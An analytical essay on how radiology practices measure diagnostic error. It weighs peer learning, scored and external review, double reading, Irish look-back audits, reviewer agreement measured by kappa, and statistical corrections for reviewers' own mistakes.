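Submissions in Sharpe's practice rose twelvefold, but that doesn't show whether radiologists made more or fewer errors. Even if every submission had been an error, radiologists could have made half as many errors while colleagues submitted 24 times as large a share of those they discovered, or twice as many while colleagues submitted six times the share. A practice that wants to know whether its reports are improving needs a check that doesn't depend on what people choose to submit.

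Some supporters are more confident than this evidence justifies. Itri, Tappouni and McEachern (2018), in *Fundamentals of Diagnostic Error in Imaging*, write that identifying errors, analysing their causes and acting on them, combined with peer learning and good leadership, "can unquestionably result in fewer diagnostic errors". A few studies measured later error rates and give the claim some support, mainly for trainees.

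The most informative paper is *Using focused missed-case conferences to reduce discrepancies in musculoskeletal studies* (2011), from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers reviewed a year of X-rays that trainees had read on call and identified 31 common and important injuries that residents or fellows (more advanced trainees) had missed or misinterpreted. Residents attended conferences on these cases between July and October 2009, and fellows did not. Residents had 55 major discrepancies involving the 31 injuries in the year before the conferences and 18 in the year after, a fall of 67%. Fellows' discrepancies fell from 25 to 21. Residents read about as many studies in the second year (5,272) as in the first (5,326), according to Medical Xpress' *Resident conferences that focus on mistakes result in higher quality of care* (2011), so a lighter workload can't explain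 the fall.

The 67% probably overstates the benefit. The researchers chose the injuries because trainees had missed them that year, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one anyway. Across all musculoskeletal X-rays, the residents' rate of major discrepancies fell by about a quarter, from 1.19% to 0.87%, which could be chance with some 5,300 studies in each year. But the fellows' misses had also helped determine the list, and theirs barely fell, so the conferences probably did some good, at least for the injuries they covered.

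An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In *Using a web-based application to enhance resident training and improve performance on-call* (2010), residents missed 64% fewer cases of three types of injury after conferences on those injuries.

Residents are easier to study than qualified radiologists because senior staff routinely check residents' preliminary reports. In the 2010 study, researchers used software to find reports that staff had changed, then graded each change as minor or major. So some of the evidence for learning from known errors comes from departments that also graded discrepancies and calculated rates. Residents may also gain more from a conference than a radiologist with 20 years' experience would.

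The results from one hospital's wider imaging work are harder to interpret. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, radiologists and intensive care doctors met twice a week to review recent scans and record imaging-related errors, three quarters of which concerned the report. Muench, Witham and colleagues (2022), in *Imaging intensive care patients*, found errors in 22.9% of the examinations discussed in the first half of a 19-month period and in 6.0% in the second half. Reporting may have improved that much, but easier cases or less thorough recording could have produced the same fall. The intensive care doctors chose which cases to bring, and those attending decided what counted as an error. The hospital also had no comparable records from before the meetings began.

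Radiologists seem to prefer peer learning. In the Pennsylvania network, 16 of 22 thought it contributed more to their development than scored review had, and only one disagreed. The Californian group's survey was just as favourable, but only 10 of 22 radiologists answered it, and Haas and colleagues acknowledge that these were probably the regular attenders. A programme that people like is more likely to last, but none of these studies measured whether patients fared better. Supporters can fairly reply that scored review is older and has no better evidence of reducing errors.

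### What the ACR requires and offers in 2026

In early 2022, 53% of the ACR members who answered a survey used peer learning and 29% did not (Sharpe, Tarrant and colleagues, 2023, *Current State of Peer Learning in Radiology*). The survey went to 20,850 members and 1,153 replied, about 6%. The researchers give a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points and note that the respondents resembled the membership in age, sex and type of practice. But members with a peer learning programme may have been more likely to reply, which the margin doesn't account for, so the true share could be well below half.

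The ACR Bulletin reports that CMS has approved peer learning as an alternative to scored review for ACR accreditation. Under the ACR rules, a facility that chooses peer learning needs a written policy that describes how radiologists will find cases other than by random selection, who runs the programme and how much time they have for it, and how lessons will lead to improvements. The facility sets its own targets for submissions and attendance. It must also commit to not using peer learning content in individual performance evaluations.

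Each year the facility documents how many cases radiologists submitted, how many of them met the targets, whether its meetings met its own standard and what improvements followed. It doesn't have to report an error rate, so it could satisfy all these requirements without knowing whether its reports were becoming more accurate.

The Californian group avoided that problem by keeping its existing random audit of 2% of cases and adding peer learning. Accreditation rules required scores at the time, but Haas and colleagues also saw the audit as a way to identify poor performers and the conferences as a way to learn. Ben Wandtke, who succeeded Larson as chair of the ACR's Commission on Quality and Safety in 2026, also has better measurement as his first priority. He told the ACR that peer learning has helped practices move towards more collaborative review, but that many quality measures still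 depend on slow manual data collection, which the commission hopes to automate.

According to the ACR, RADPEER QI, the planned successor to RADPEER, keeps the existing review process and adds a peer learning leader role and tools for tracking learning cases and preparing conferences. It appears to be running late, since the ACR promised a launch "this summer" in its notice *Next-Generation Peer Review with Peer Learning* and the programme page still lists it as coming soon. Groups that rely on its peer learning side for accreditation will have to keep those submissions separate from the scores hospitals use to evaluate radiologists.

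## The case for independent reviewers who do not know the author

A practice needs scores to calculate its error rate, but in peer review those scores come from colleagues grading one another. Supporters of external review would keep the random sample and the grades but have experts from outside the practice re-read the cases. An outsider has no working relationship to protect and no reason to fear a harsh score in return. The practice can also withhold the author's name and the original report from the reviewer so that neither can influence the grade.

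A practice can adopt any of these safeguards without the others. Colleagues can review reports without knowing who wrote them, as the abdominal imaging group described earlier did, and outside reviewers may know whose work they are checking. The main figures in favour of external review come from a study of outside reviewers, and it is unclear whether they were also blinded.

### An outside panel's results

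Christopher Merritt and Evelyn Baram-Clothier report these figures in *IMAGE INTERPRETATION DISCREPANCY RATES MEASURED BY EXTERNAL PEER REVIEW*, an abstract they presented at two radiology meetings in 2010 and 2011. Between 2002 and 2008, the American Medical Foundation for Peer Review and Education (AMF), a non-profit consultancy, reviewed more than 12,600 interpretations by 42 radiologists in five group practices. A panel of experienced academic radiologists re-read 200 to 300 randomly selected cases for each radiologist.

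The panel sorted discrepancies into six classes:

- 0: a minor incidental finding
- 1: a miss that a general radiologist would not be expected to diagnose
- 2: a miss of a subtle finding, with no impact on care
- 3: a miss of an apparent finding
- 4: a gross error
- 5: an overdiagnosis

Merritt and Baram-Clothier count classes 3 and 4 as significant errors. The panel found such errors in 3.5% of reports, and departments' overall rates ranged from 2.5% to 4.21%. Rates were lowest for ultrasound and plain X-rays and highest for body imaging and neuroradiology. Merritt and Baram-Clothier mention no pathology or follow-up that confirmed the errors.

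Individual radiologists' measured rates ranged from less than 1% to more than 7%. Some of that spread must be luck, because even if all 42 had the same true rate of 3.5%, a panel that checked 300 cases for each would typically measure rates from a little over 1% to about 6%.

The outside panel's rate is almost nine times the 0.4% significant discrepancy rate given in the 2009 white paper on RADPEER scoring. If the two programmes checked similar reports and graded them the same way, and if the panel was right, internal reviewers were recording about one in nine significant errors. Merritt and Baram-Clothier describe external rates as "up to 10 times higher" than internal ones and suggest that external review is more objective. The American Medical Foundation's *Radiology Peer Review* page, which advertises the service to hospitals, makes the same claim without the words "up to".

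### Testing the ninefold gap

The two scales differ in ways that have opposite effects on the gap between their results. RADPEER reviewers can give a 3 or 4 for an overcall, but AMF put overcalls in a separate class and left them out of the 3.5%. The panel noted them in a further 1 to 2% of reports, so including them would widen the gap. But AMF's scale has no obvious place for a subtle miss that did affect the patient's care. A RADPEER reviewer would give such a miss a 2, which does not count as significant, while an AMF reviewer may well have put it in class 3.

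Grading could account for much of the difference. RADPEER's reviewers recorded some discrepancy in 2.9% of reports, not far below the panel's 3.5%, but gave most of them the mildest score. So they may have noticed many of the misses that an outside panel would call significant, but judged them more leniently. The comparison with AMF can't show whether reviewers excused these errors or never saw them, which are different problems for a patient or a hospital.

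The outside panel may also have raised false alarms. When errors are rare, a few false alarms change the estimate a lot, as the formula for the recorded rate shows. The table below assumes that the panel caught every significant error and that RADPEER's reviewers raised no false alarms.

| Share of correct reports the panel wrongly flagged | True rate of significant errors | Share of them that RADPEER recorded |
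|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | About one in nine |
| 1% | 2.5% | About one in six |
| 2% | 1.5% | About one in four |
| 3% | 0.5% | Nearly four in five |

A false flag rate of 3% would explain most of the gap, but Merritt and Baram-Clothier do not report the rate. They also do not say whether one or several panel members read each case, or whether the panel saw the original report before reading the case.

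The practices may not have been typical either. AMF's web page describes a large medical centre that asked for a review because it was concerned about its radiologists' accuracy. Other hospitals commission reviews before renewing a radiology group's contract. If the five practices came to AMF for similar reasons, their error rates could have been above average. The mix of scans may also have differed from RADPEER's, and AMF's results show that the type of scan matters.

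The American Medical Foundation (AMF) also has an interest in the result. Its *Medical Peer Review Overview, Background and Goals* describes AMF as the leading American consulting agency for hospital peer review, and Merritt leads its radiology team. A full paper could have answered some of the questions about method, but AMF's *Publications* page, which includes work from as late as December 2021, still marks the abstract "Publication Pending".

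Merritt and Baram-Clothier write that their results agree with earlier external reviews, which found significant errors in 3 to 4% of studies. The 1998 Siegle study, also an external review, found a similar rate of 3.0%, by far the highest rate of significant errors among the studies compared earlier. Its second author was Evelyn M. Baram, almost certainly Evelyn Baram-Clothier. AMF lists both works as its own, and its web page describes them as reports of its department audits, covering about 24,000 examinations in total. This matches the combined total of 23,694 from the two studies (11,094 and 12,600). The two high estimates therefore come from one organisation and probably share much of their method. AMF's reviewers found similar rates in two sets of hospitals, but this doesn't independently confirm that outside reviewers in general find this many errors.

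### How double reading rates vary

Studies of double reading, in which two radiologists interpret the same images, come from many more organisations. Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 of them, excluding screening programmes and checks on trainees. They found rates of significant discrepancies from 0.4% to 22%, and attribute most of the variation to the setting. The studies below, all from their review, illustrate the range.

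| Study | Scans | Second reader | Serious discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan 2006 | 1,081 emergency head CTs | Neuroradiologists | 0.4% |
| Babiarz and Yousem 2012 | 1,000 neuroradiology cases | Another neuroradiologist at the same institution | 2% |
| Lian 2011 | 503 CT angiograms of the head and neck | Two neuroradiologists reading together, blinded | 4% of cases |
| Zan 2010 | 4,534 brain and spine CT and MRI scans from outside | Neuroradiologists | 7.7% |
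| Briggs 2008 | 506 neurological CT and MRI scans | Neuroradiologists | 13% |
| Eakins 2012 | 773 cases referred to a children's hospital | Paediatric radiologists | 22% |

Specialists did the re-reading for both the highest and lowest discrepancy rates, so using a specialist reviewer does not by itself produce a high rate. The patients in the Eakins study had been referred to a children's hospital, and many probably had conditions that a general radiologist seldom sees. Many emergency head CTs are normal scans with little to miss.

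Specialist knowledge still matters when the cases are similar. Bell and Patel compared reviewers of body CTs that non-specialists had read after hours at one hospital. Core members of the abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of 742 cases, and more loosely attached members found them in 2.0% of 561. The gap is unlikely to be chance, though the two groups may have received somewhat different cases. A practice could double its recorded rate by having its core specialists do the reviewing, without outside reviewers or any change in the reports.

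Specialists may also inflate the rate. Geijer and Geijer point out that the second reader usually served as the standard of truth, so every disagreement counted against the first. Two of the studies had other evidence for some cases, and the second reading was more accurate than the first in 84% of those cases in the Zan study and 90% in the Eakins study. So most of those disagreements were real errors by the first reader, but some were not. Cases that reach a firm diagnosis are also not a random sample.

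Reviewers also seem to find more discrepancies when they are blinded to the first report. A 2014 review of CT studies by Wu and colleagues, which Geijer and Geijer cite, found major discrepancies in 2.4% of cases overall and in fewer where the second reader had seen the first report. The studies used different scans, so blinding may not be the only reason for the difference.

A Dutch study of lung cancer on chest X-rays offers a cleaner comparison, because Quekel and colleagues had radiologists read the same 100 X-rays both alone and together. A single reader found 33% of the cancers. Two readers working independently found 46% between them, but two who read together and agreed on an answer found only 37%. The independent pairs also wrongly marked more cancer-free X-rays as suspicious, 13% compared with 8% for both single readers and those who read together. If reviewers record more errors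 after blinding, some of the increase may therefore be false flags.

One remedy is to have a third radiologist read the X-ray without knowing what the first two disagreed about, and let that reading settle the matter. In a 1978 study of 100 chest X-rays, Hessel and colleagues found that this was the best of several ways to combine independent readings, and that it reduced errors by 37%.

This takes a lot of specialist time. Geijer and Geijer cite a Norwegian estimate that double reading a third of all studies took 20 to 25% of working hours in the hospitals concerned. Giles Maskell, a past president of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, nevertheless argues in *The practice of radiology needs to change* for compulsory, independent second readings of some high-stakes scans, such as those for suspected cancer. A second reading at that stage can still help the patient, unlike a RADPEER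 score on an old report.

### How much internal review misses

Supporters of external review can also point to general estimates of error. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the everyday rate at 3 to 5% of reports, citing the radiologist Leonard Berlin. AMF's 3.5% falls inside that range, but Brady's estimate isn't limited to significant errors. The fairer comparison is with RADPEER's rate for discrepancies of every grade, which is 2.9%, just below the range. Brady also stresses that many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion.

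Colleagues who re-read each other's work under different conditions provide better evidence that internal review falls short. In the Babiarz and Yousem study, neuroradiologists at a single institution found clinically significant discrepancies in 2% of cases, five times RADPEER's 0.4%. The 2.7% in the Harvey study also came from colleagues, who decided as a group that those reports should change. The fivefold rise at Loyola happened without outside reviewers as well. These readers knew the department and in some cases probably recognised the work, so being a colleague doesn't by itself keep the rate as low as RADPEER's. The conditions of routine review, such as a quick look back at an old scan in the middle of other work, may matter as much.

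These comparisons suggest that routine scored review records well under half of the significant discrepancies that a careful second reading would find, and perhaps only about a fifth. The Loyola and Babiarz comparisons both give roughly a fifth, though one covers a single department and the other only neuroradiology. AMF's figure of one in nine is possible but probably extreme. None of these numbers directly measures reviewer sensitivity.

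### Two Irish look-backs

When a hospital fears that a radiologist has been missing serious disease, it may order a look-back, a re-reading of that person's past work. Look-backs are useful here because they cover nearly every report of a given kind and usually leave a record of how the problem was discovered.

The first of two large Irish examples concerned a locum, a temporary consultant who worked at hospitals in Drogheda and Navan from August 2006 to August 2007. The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, described the case in *Review of Chest X-Rays and CT Scans at Louth Meath Hospitals* (2008). In September 2007, a few weeks after the locum left, a consultant physician told managers that two patients' lung cancers might have gone unreported on chest X-rays.

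The hospitals had never carried out a sampling audit of this kind, so routine review couldn't have revealed the problem, though radiologists did discuss interesting and difficult cases with other doctors at weekly meetings. Managers first proposed re-reading 20% of the locum's work, but the outside bodies they consulted couldn't agree on a method. Two more suspected cases emerged in early 2008. At the end of March, six months after the first warning, the hospitals and health authorities agreed on a full review of the chest X-rays.

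Reviewers re-read 5,835 chest X-rays and 67 CT scans from 4,936 patients. They included radiologists from the same hospitals as well as outsiders, and they had the original reports and the patients' earlier and later images. They also knew the reason for the review, which the HSE acknowledges makes reviewers more sensitive than in ordinary work.

The first reviewers raised some concern about 618 patients. A panel of three radiologists, two of them external, then reviewed those cases and decided that more than half of them, 339, needed no further action. The panel confirmed a minor unreported finding in 270 patients and a delayed diagnosis of lung cancer in 9. If the panel was right, the first reviewers had flagged about 7% of the patients whose reports needed no action. Most of those flags were probably for small things, and the reviewers had been told to put patient safety first, so the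 figure doesn't carry over to AMF's panel. But it shows that experts who are looking for mistakes can easily reach a false flag rate well above a true error rate of 1 or 2%.

The organisers also checked cases in which the first reviewer had found nothing wrong, which the Alberta pilot did not do. A second radiologist re-read 553 of them without knowing they were part of an audit, and found no significant problem. This is reassuring, but even if 0.5% of such cases had contained a serious miss, there would have been about a 6% chance of finding none in 553.

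Doctors had already diagnosed all nine patients when the look-back began, and eight had died by the time the HSE published its findings. The re-reading found no new lung cancers on the old X-rays. A routine audit of a random 2% of these patients would probably have found none of the nine, even if reviewers spotted every missed cancer in the sample, because the sample had a five in six chance of including none of them. The proposed 20% sample would have included about two on average.

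It is also hard to tell how unusual the locum was. The HSE cites a British and a Dutch study in which radiologists missed 19% of lung cancers that were visible in retrospect. Nobody re-read the other radiologists' X-rays for comparison. The locum responded to the review by raising the problem of hindsight. In one study of earlier mammograms that Brady describes, reviewers saw signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they read them blind and in 75% when they knew what had happened later. The review group still judged the discrepancies serious enough to refer the locum to the Irish and British medical regulators.

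The second look-back, at University Hospital Kerry, covered a locum's work from March 2016 to July 2017. JOE.ie reported that managers learned of a missed cancer in July 2017 and that two more patients with obvious cancers came forward in August. The deputy prime minister told parliament that complaints about the consultant had triggered the review, according to The Journal (2018). Again the warning came from patients whose disease had become apparent, and none of these accounts mentions a routine check of reports.

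Ireland had a national quality programme for radiology by then. Brady describes how it collected peer review data from hospitals' imaging systems and set benchmarks, such as the percentage of reports a department reviewed. A department could meet such a benchmark without anyone re-reading the reports that mattered. Health service managers had also examined the Kerry department before anyone questioned the locum's work. The Irish Times' *Kerry hospital review highlights out-of-hours procedures* describes findings about staffing and working practices. An outside inspection like this may be useful, but it does not replace looking at the scans.

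The look-back covered 46,234 scans from 26,754 patients and involved six external radiologists, according to RTÉ News. Reviewers agreed with the report, or found only a trivial difference, in 44,831 cases. They found 1,298 unreported findings that were unlikely to matter clinically and 105 of potential or definite concern. The hospital recalled 422 patients. Eleven had a delayed cancer diagnosis, and four of them had died by the time the review was published. The Irish Times' *Scan reading errors at Kerry hospital linked to four premature deaths* reported serious errors in almost 1,300 scans, but that appears to be the number of findings that reviewers thought unlikely to matter.

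Reviewers found discrepancies in 3.0% of the locum's reports and potentially serious ones in 0.2%. RADPEER's figures for ordinary practice were 2.9% and 0.4%, and AMF's panel found significant errors in 3.5% of reports by radiologists in general. These figures can't be compared closely because the Kerry reviewers graded the clinical importance of a finding, while the others graded mainly how obvious it was. But an auditor who saw only the 3.0% would have had little reason to single out this radiologist, even though 11 patients had waited too long for a cancer diagnosis.

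## Whether reviewers agree on what counts as an error

Comparing the Kerry locum's discrepancy rate with other practices' rates makes sense only if different reviewers would score the same report similarly. In studies that gave several radiologists the same cases, agreement ranged from little better than chance to almost perfect, depending on the cases and what the radiologists had to judge.

### Agreement beyond chance

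The percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree can be misleading, because reviewers who rarely object will agree on most cases even if they object to different reports. If two reviewers check the same 100 reports and each flags a different 10, they still agree on the other 80.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
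| First reviewer passes | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 reports. But if each had flagged 10 reports at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, with both flagging 1 (10% of 10%) and both passing 81 (90% of 90%). Kappa measures how far reviewers get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

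Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, gives one scheme in which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent, but warns that such schemes are controversial because nobody can prove them right.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each reviewer had flagged 50 of the 100 reports and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.76. The teaching note *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* calls this the base rate problem. The same rate of agreement can therefore produce a poor kappa in one study and an excellent one in another.

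### Grading cases already in dispute

The best-known test of the RADPEER scale produced very low agreement. For *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), Bender, Linnau and colleagues took 25 discrepant cases from their quality assurance database and asked 21 specialist radiologists to score them. The radiologists were given a description of each discrepancy, so they only had to grade it, not find it. They also saw the anonymised images and the reason for the scan, but not the report or its author's name.

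Kappa on the full scale was 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16). Bender and colleagues also split the scale into two groups, with 3 and 4 together because those scores send a case for further review. Kappa rose only to 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27). If reviewers put half of the cases in each group, a kappa of 0.20 means that two reviewers would agree on 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement did not differ significantly between subgroups of specialists.

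In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy at all. This count may exaggerate their disagreement, because 21 people scored each case. If a single dissenter was enough for a case to count as disputed, and each radiologist had an independent 7% chance of seeing no discrepancy, about 20 of the 25 cases would have been disputed. The kappa values are better evidence of poor agreement, because one dissenter among 21 barely affects them.

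A British study found much the same at ordinary departmental meetings. In *Interrater variation in scoring radiological discrepancies*, Mucci, Murray and colleagues (2013) collected the scores radiologists gave to 161 discrepancies at six meetings, with 11 to 16 people scoring at each. The scale ran from 0 for no error to 3 for a major one. The average kappa was 0.17. The study did not use the RADPEER scale, so the problem isn't peculiar to that scale's wording.

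However, both studies used only cases that someone had already disputed, which lowers kappa. No reviewer would object to most reports in a routine sample, and leaving those reports out removes most of the easy agreement. Suppose two reviewers grade 100 disputed cases. Both call 30 serious, both call another 30 not serious, and they disagree on the other 40. Their kappa is 0.20, as in the Bender study. If the sample also contained 300 reports that both reviewers would pass, their kappa would be 0.54. The low figures are a fair guide to agreement when a committee grades contested cases, but they understate agreement in routine review.

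Agreement is also higher when the question is narrower. In *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (2016), two fellows independently compared two reports on each of 2,326 scans, one from an outside hospital and one from the academic centre, and graded how much they differed on a five-point scale. Their weighted kappa was 0.93, which isn't directly comparable with 0.11 because weighting gives partial credit for near misses. The fellows had to judge whether the difference between the reports would change treatment, but not whether a competent radiologist should have seen the finding. Many of the pairs must also have been easy, since only 26% differed in a clinically important way.

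Two smaller results fall in between. In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, two radiologists scored discrepancies in 70 scans, about two thirds of which had none, with a kappa of 0.67. In *From Revisions to Insights*, radiologists graded the severity of changes that colleagues had made to draft reports. Kappa was 0.35 for the exact grade and 0.62 with partial credit for near misses. Much of the disagreement was between neighbouring grades, which matters little for a rough ranking of cases but a lot if a practice excuses a 2 and counts a 3 against the reader.

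### Agreement on ordinary cases

The Bern study comes closer to routine review, because its three reviewers scored an ordinary selection of reports with the original report in view. Maurer and colleagues drew 30 reports at random from each of five types of examination. The most experienced reviewer flagged 3.3% of the 150 reports, and the other two flagged 10.7% and 12.7%. A practice that used only the most experienced reviewer would have recorded a rate close to those in the RADPEER-based studies, while one that used either of the others would have recorded a rate three to four times as high for the same reports.

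The reviewers still agreed more than these figures suggest. All three passed 129 of the 150 reports, so their 40 flags fell on only 21 reports. Kappa for flagging a report at all must therefore have been between 0.42 and 0.56. The two less experienced reviewers must have flagged at least 14 of the same reports, so the kappa between them was at least 0.77. The experienced reviewer's kappa with either of them was at most 0.45. Most of the disagreement was therefore between the experienced reviewer, who flagged few reports, and the other two, who flagged more and mostly the same ones.

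Maurer and colleagues suggest that less experienced radiologists give more adverse scores because they are more cautious. But the experienced reviewer spent much less time on each report, an average of 34 seconds compared with 74 and 73 for the others, and so may have overlooked some problems. The study can't separate the two explanations because nobody knew the right answer for all 150 reports.

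Where later evidence existed, it supported some flags and not others. Maurer and colleagues list outcomes for 12 of the flagged findings:

- Follow-up did not confirm three of them: a possible infection around the lung, a possible case of diverticulitis and a kidney cyst that a reviewer thought deserved a more worrying classification.
- At least four were real but made no difference to treatment, including a small fracture of the collarbone and an enlarged heart that doctors already knew about.
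- One was a small tumour in the bladder wall, which a biopsy confirmed, in a patient with a history of such tumours.

At least one of the less experienced reviewers gave the bladder report a 3. The most experienced reviewer gave no 3s, and so scored it 2 at worst. The harsher score seems better here, but the original reader was probably right on the three unconfirmed findings.

Reviewers also took longer when they disagreed, presumably because they checked the images again before criticising a colleague. Reviews averaged 55 seconds for a score of 1, 105 for a 2 and 144 for a 3. Times also varied by type of scan, from 20 seconds for a mammogram to 36 for a plain X-ray and 90 for an abdominal CT. Since plain X-rays make up most of the hospital's work, reviews of its actual mix would average about 43 seconds, compared with 60 in the study. From this, Maurer and colleagues estimate that reviewing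 a whole year's examinations would take 1,221 hours, about half of a full-time radiologist's working year. They give the number of examinations as 102,227, although their counts by type add up to 103,227.

The Bern reviewers could see the report they were judging, an influence that a study in Montreal removed. Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, put 119 randomly chosen head scans back into the daily workload, so that a second neuroradiologist reported each one within two days as if it were new. The eight readers knew a study was under way but could not tell which patients were in it.

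The two readers agreed on whether a scan showed any clinically relevant finding with a kappa of 0.86. But their reports fully matched on those findings in only 75.6% of cases. In 15.1%, one reader mentioned something the other left out, or the two contradicted each other. In another 9.2%, both described the same finding but differed on its location or severity. For example, in some patients with a known brain tumour, one reader reported that the tumour had grown and the other that it was stable. Both reports count as abnormal, so this disagreement doesn't lower a kappa that measures only whether readers saw something relevant.

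Guérin and colleagues expected a discrepancy rate of around 5%. They think the rate was higher mainly because neither reader saw the other's report. They cite the 2014 review of CT studies by Wu and colleagues, in which the rate of major discrepancies was 12.1% when the second reader could not see the first report and 2.0% when they could. They also suspect that reviewers in an official audit report only the most serious discrepancies, out of charity towards colleagues. Most of the Montreal discrepancies had little effect on patients' care, and some were differences in judgement about what was worth mentioning.

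### Correcting a rate for reviewers' mistakes

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so kappa alone can't turn a recorded rate into an error rate. For that, an auditor needs reviewer sensitivity and the false flag rate. Take 10,000 reports, of which 3.5% contain a significant error, as the outside American panel found. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct reports, the result is:

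| | Reports | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 350 | 210 |
| Correct | 9,650 | 193 |
| Total | 10,000 | 403 |

The flagged rate of 4.0% is reasonably close to the true rate of 3.5%, but only 210 of the 403 flags are right, and reviewers missed 140 errors. A practice that counted each flag against the radiologist would be unfair nearly half the time.

Someone who knows the two reviewer rates can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one:

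true error rate = (flagged rate − false flag rate) / (sensitivity − false flag rate).

In the example, this is (0.0403 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), which gives back 3.5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Ausvet, which provides an online calculator for the correction, credits it to a 1978 article by Rogan and Gladen.

Small errors in the assumed rates change the answer a great deal. The next table shows what an auditor would conclude from the same flagged rate of 4.03%.

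| Assumed sensitivity | False flag rate 1% | False flag rate 2% | False flag rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.8% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 5.1% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

The false flag rate affects the estimate most because correct reports far outnumber wrong ones. Raising it from 1% to 3% cuts the estimate by about two thirds, while doubling the assumed sensitivity changes the estimate less.

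The correction also widens the margin of error. With 2,000 reviews, the margin around a flagged rate of 4.0% is about 0.9 percentage points either way. After the correction, it is about 1.5 points, even if the auditor knows both reviewer rates exactly.

If the assumed false flag rate is higher than the flagged rate, the corrected error rate is negative, which, as Ausvet's calculator indicates, means the assumptions don't fit the data. The Alberta pilot recorded discrepancies in 0.7% of reports, so its reviewers can't have been wrongly flagging 2% of correct ones, unless the sample was very unusual. The low rate limits how often they could have flagged correct reports, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

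A practice could instead reduce the mistakes by using several reviewers and accepting the majority's verdict. If three reviewers with the same rates as above made their mistakes independently, the majority would wrongly flag only about 0.1% of correct reports, and about 95% of its flags would be right. This would be much fairer to individual radiologists, but it would triple the cost of review and still undercount errors. The majority would catch only 65% of errors, hardly more than a single reviewer, because two people have to notice the same problem. It would flag 2.4% of reports when 3.5% were wrong.

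Real panels probably do less well than this, because a faint or ambiguous finding is hard for every member. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, two separate panels of three radiologists read the same 1,100 chest X-rays. Agreement on nodules, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which works much like kappa), was 0.18 between two individuals and 0.37 between the majority verdicts of the two panels. For fractures it rose from 0.51 to 0.64, and to 0.74 when the members of each panel resolved their disagreements. Using panels improved agreement, but two panels of radiologists could still disagree about whether a patient had a nodule.

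### Estimating reviewers' mistakes from their disagreements

If no answer key exists, an auditor can try to infer the reviewers' error rates from how often they disagree. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (Äijö, Elgort and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this, the Bayesian Inter-Reviewer Agreement Rate method, which needs several reviewers for only a small part of the sample.

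They describe it for an examination in which the reader grades one condition as 0, 1 or 2. On a knee MRI, for instance, a ligament might be normal, partly torn or completely torn. The method has three stages:

1. Three reviewers independently grade the same 300 randomly chosen examinations. They don't have to reach a consensus. From the pattern of agreement among the four grades for each examination (the original reader's and the three reviewers'), a statistical model estimates how common each true grade is and how often readers and reviewers give each grade to each kind of patient.
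2. The auditor uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to work out how likely each true grade is for every combination of the reader's grade and a reviewer's grade.
3. For the rest of the sample, one reviewer checks each examination. The auditor no longer counts a discrepancy as one error, but as the probability that the original reader was wrong, and adds these fractions up.

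The mathematical supplement to *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* gives an example in which 50% of patients truly have grade 0, 30% grade 1 and 20% grade 2. The original reader gave a patient a 0 and the reviewer gave a 1. For each possible true grade, the auditor multiplies the share of patients who have that grade by the probability that a reader would give such a patient a 0 and the probability that a reviewer would give such a patient a 1.

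| True grade | How common | Reader gives 0 | Reviewer gives 1 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0319 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.0420 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0040 | 5% |

In this discrepancy, there is a 54% chance that the reviewer is right, a 41% chance that the original reader was right, and a 5% chance that both were wrong. The auditor therefore counts it as 0.59 of an error, which is the chance that the original reader was wrong. Even when both give a 0, there is an almost 3% chance that the patient has a tear, and the auditor adds that fraction to the total.

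Äijö and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they could set the true error rate. They simulated 100 radiologists who each graded 17% of examinations wrongly. The reviewers included more accurate, equally accurate and less accurate radiologists, with error rates from 13% to 22%. Four of the approaches used 9,000 reviews in total, and one used three times as many.

| Approach | Reviews | Typical gap from the true 17% (percentage points) | Range covering 95% of results |
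|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per examination | 9,000 | +9.4 | +0.7 to +18.8 |
| Majority of three, fewer examinations | 9,000 | +2.9 | −10.6 to +20.1 |
| Majority of three, same number of examinations | 27,000 | +3.2 | −5.0 to +12.0 |
| Bayesian method | 9,000 | −0.6 | −5.6 to +4.8 |
| Reviewers who are never wrong | 9,000 | 0.0 | −6.9 to +8.1 |

With ordinary single review, a radiologist who was wrong 17% of the time typically appeared to be wrong about 26% of the time, because every mistake by a reviewer counted against the radiologist under review. Even when all the reviewers were more accurate than the people they reviewed, single review overstated the error rate by 9.4 points. When they were all less accurate, single review overstated it by 15.1 points, a majority panel by 5.1 and the Bayesian method by 1.2. The Bayesian method needed little extra work, since its average error was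 close to zero with more than 100 triple-reviewed examinations.

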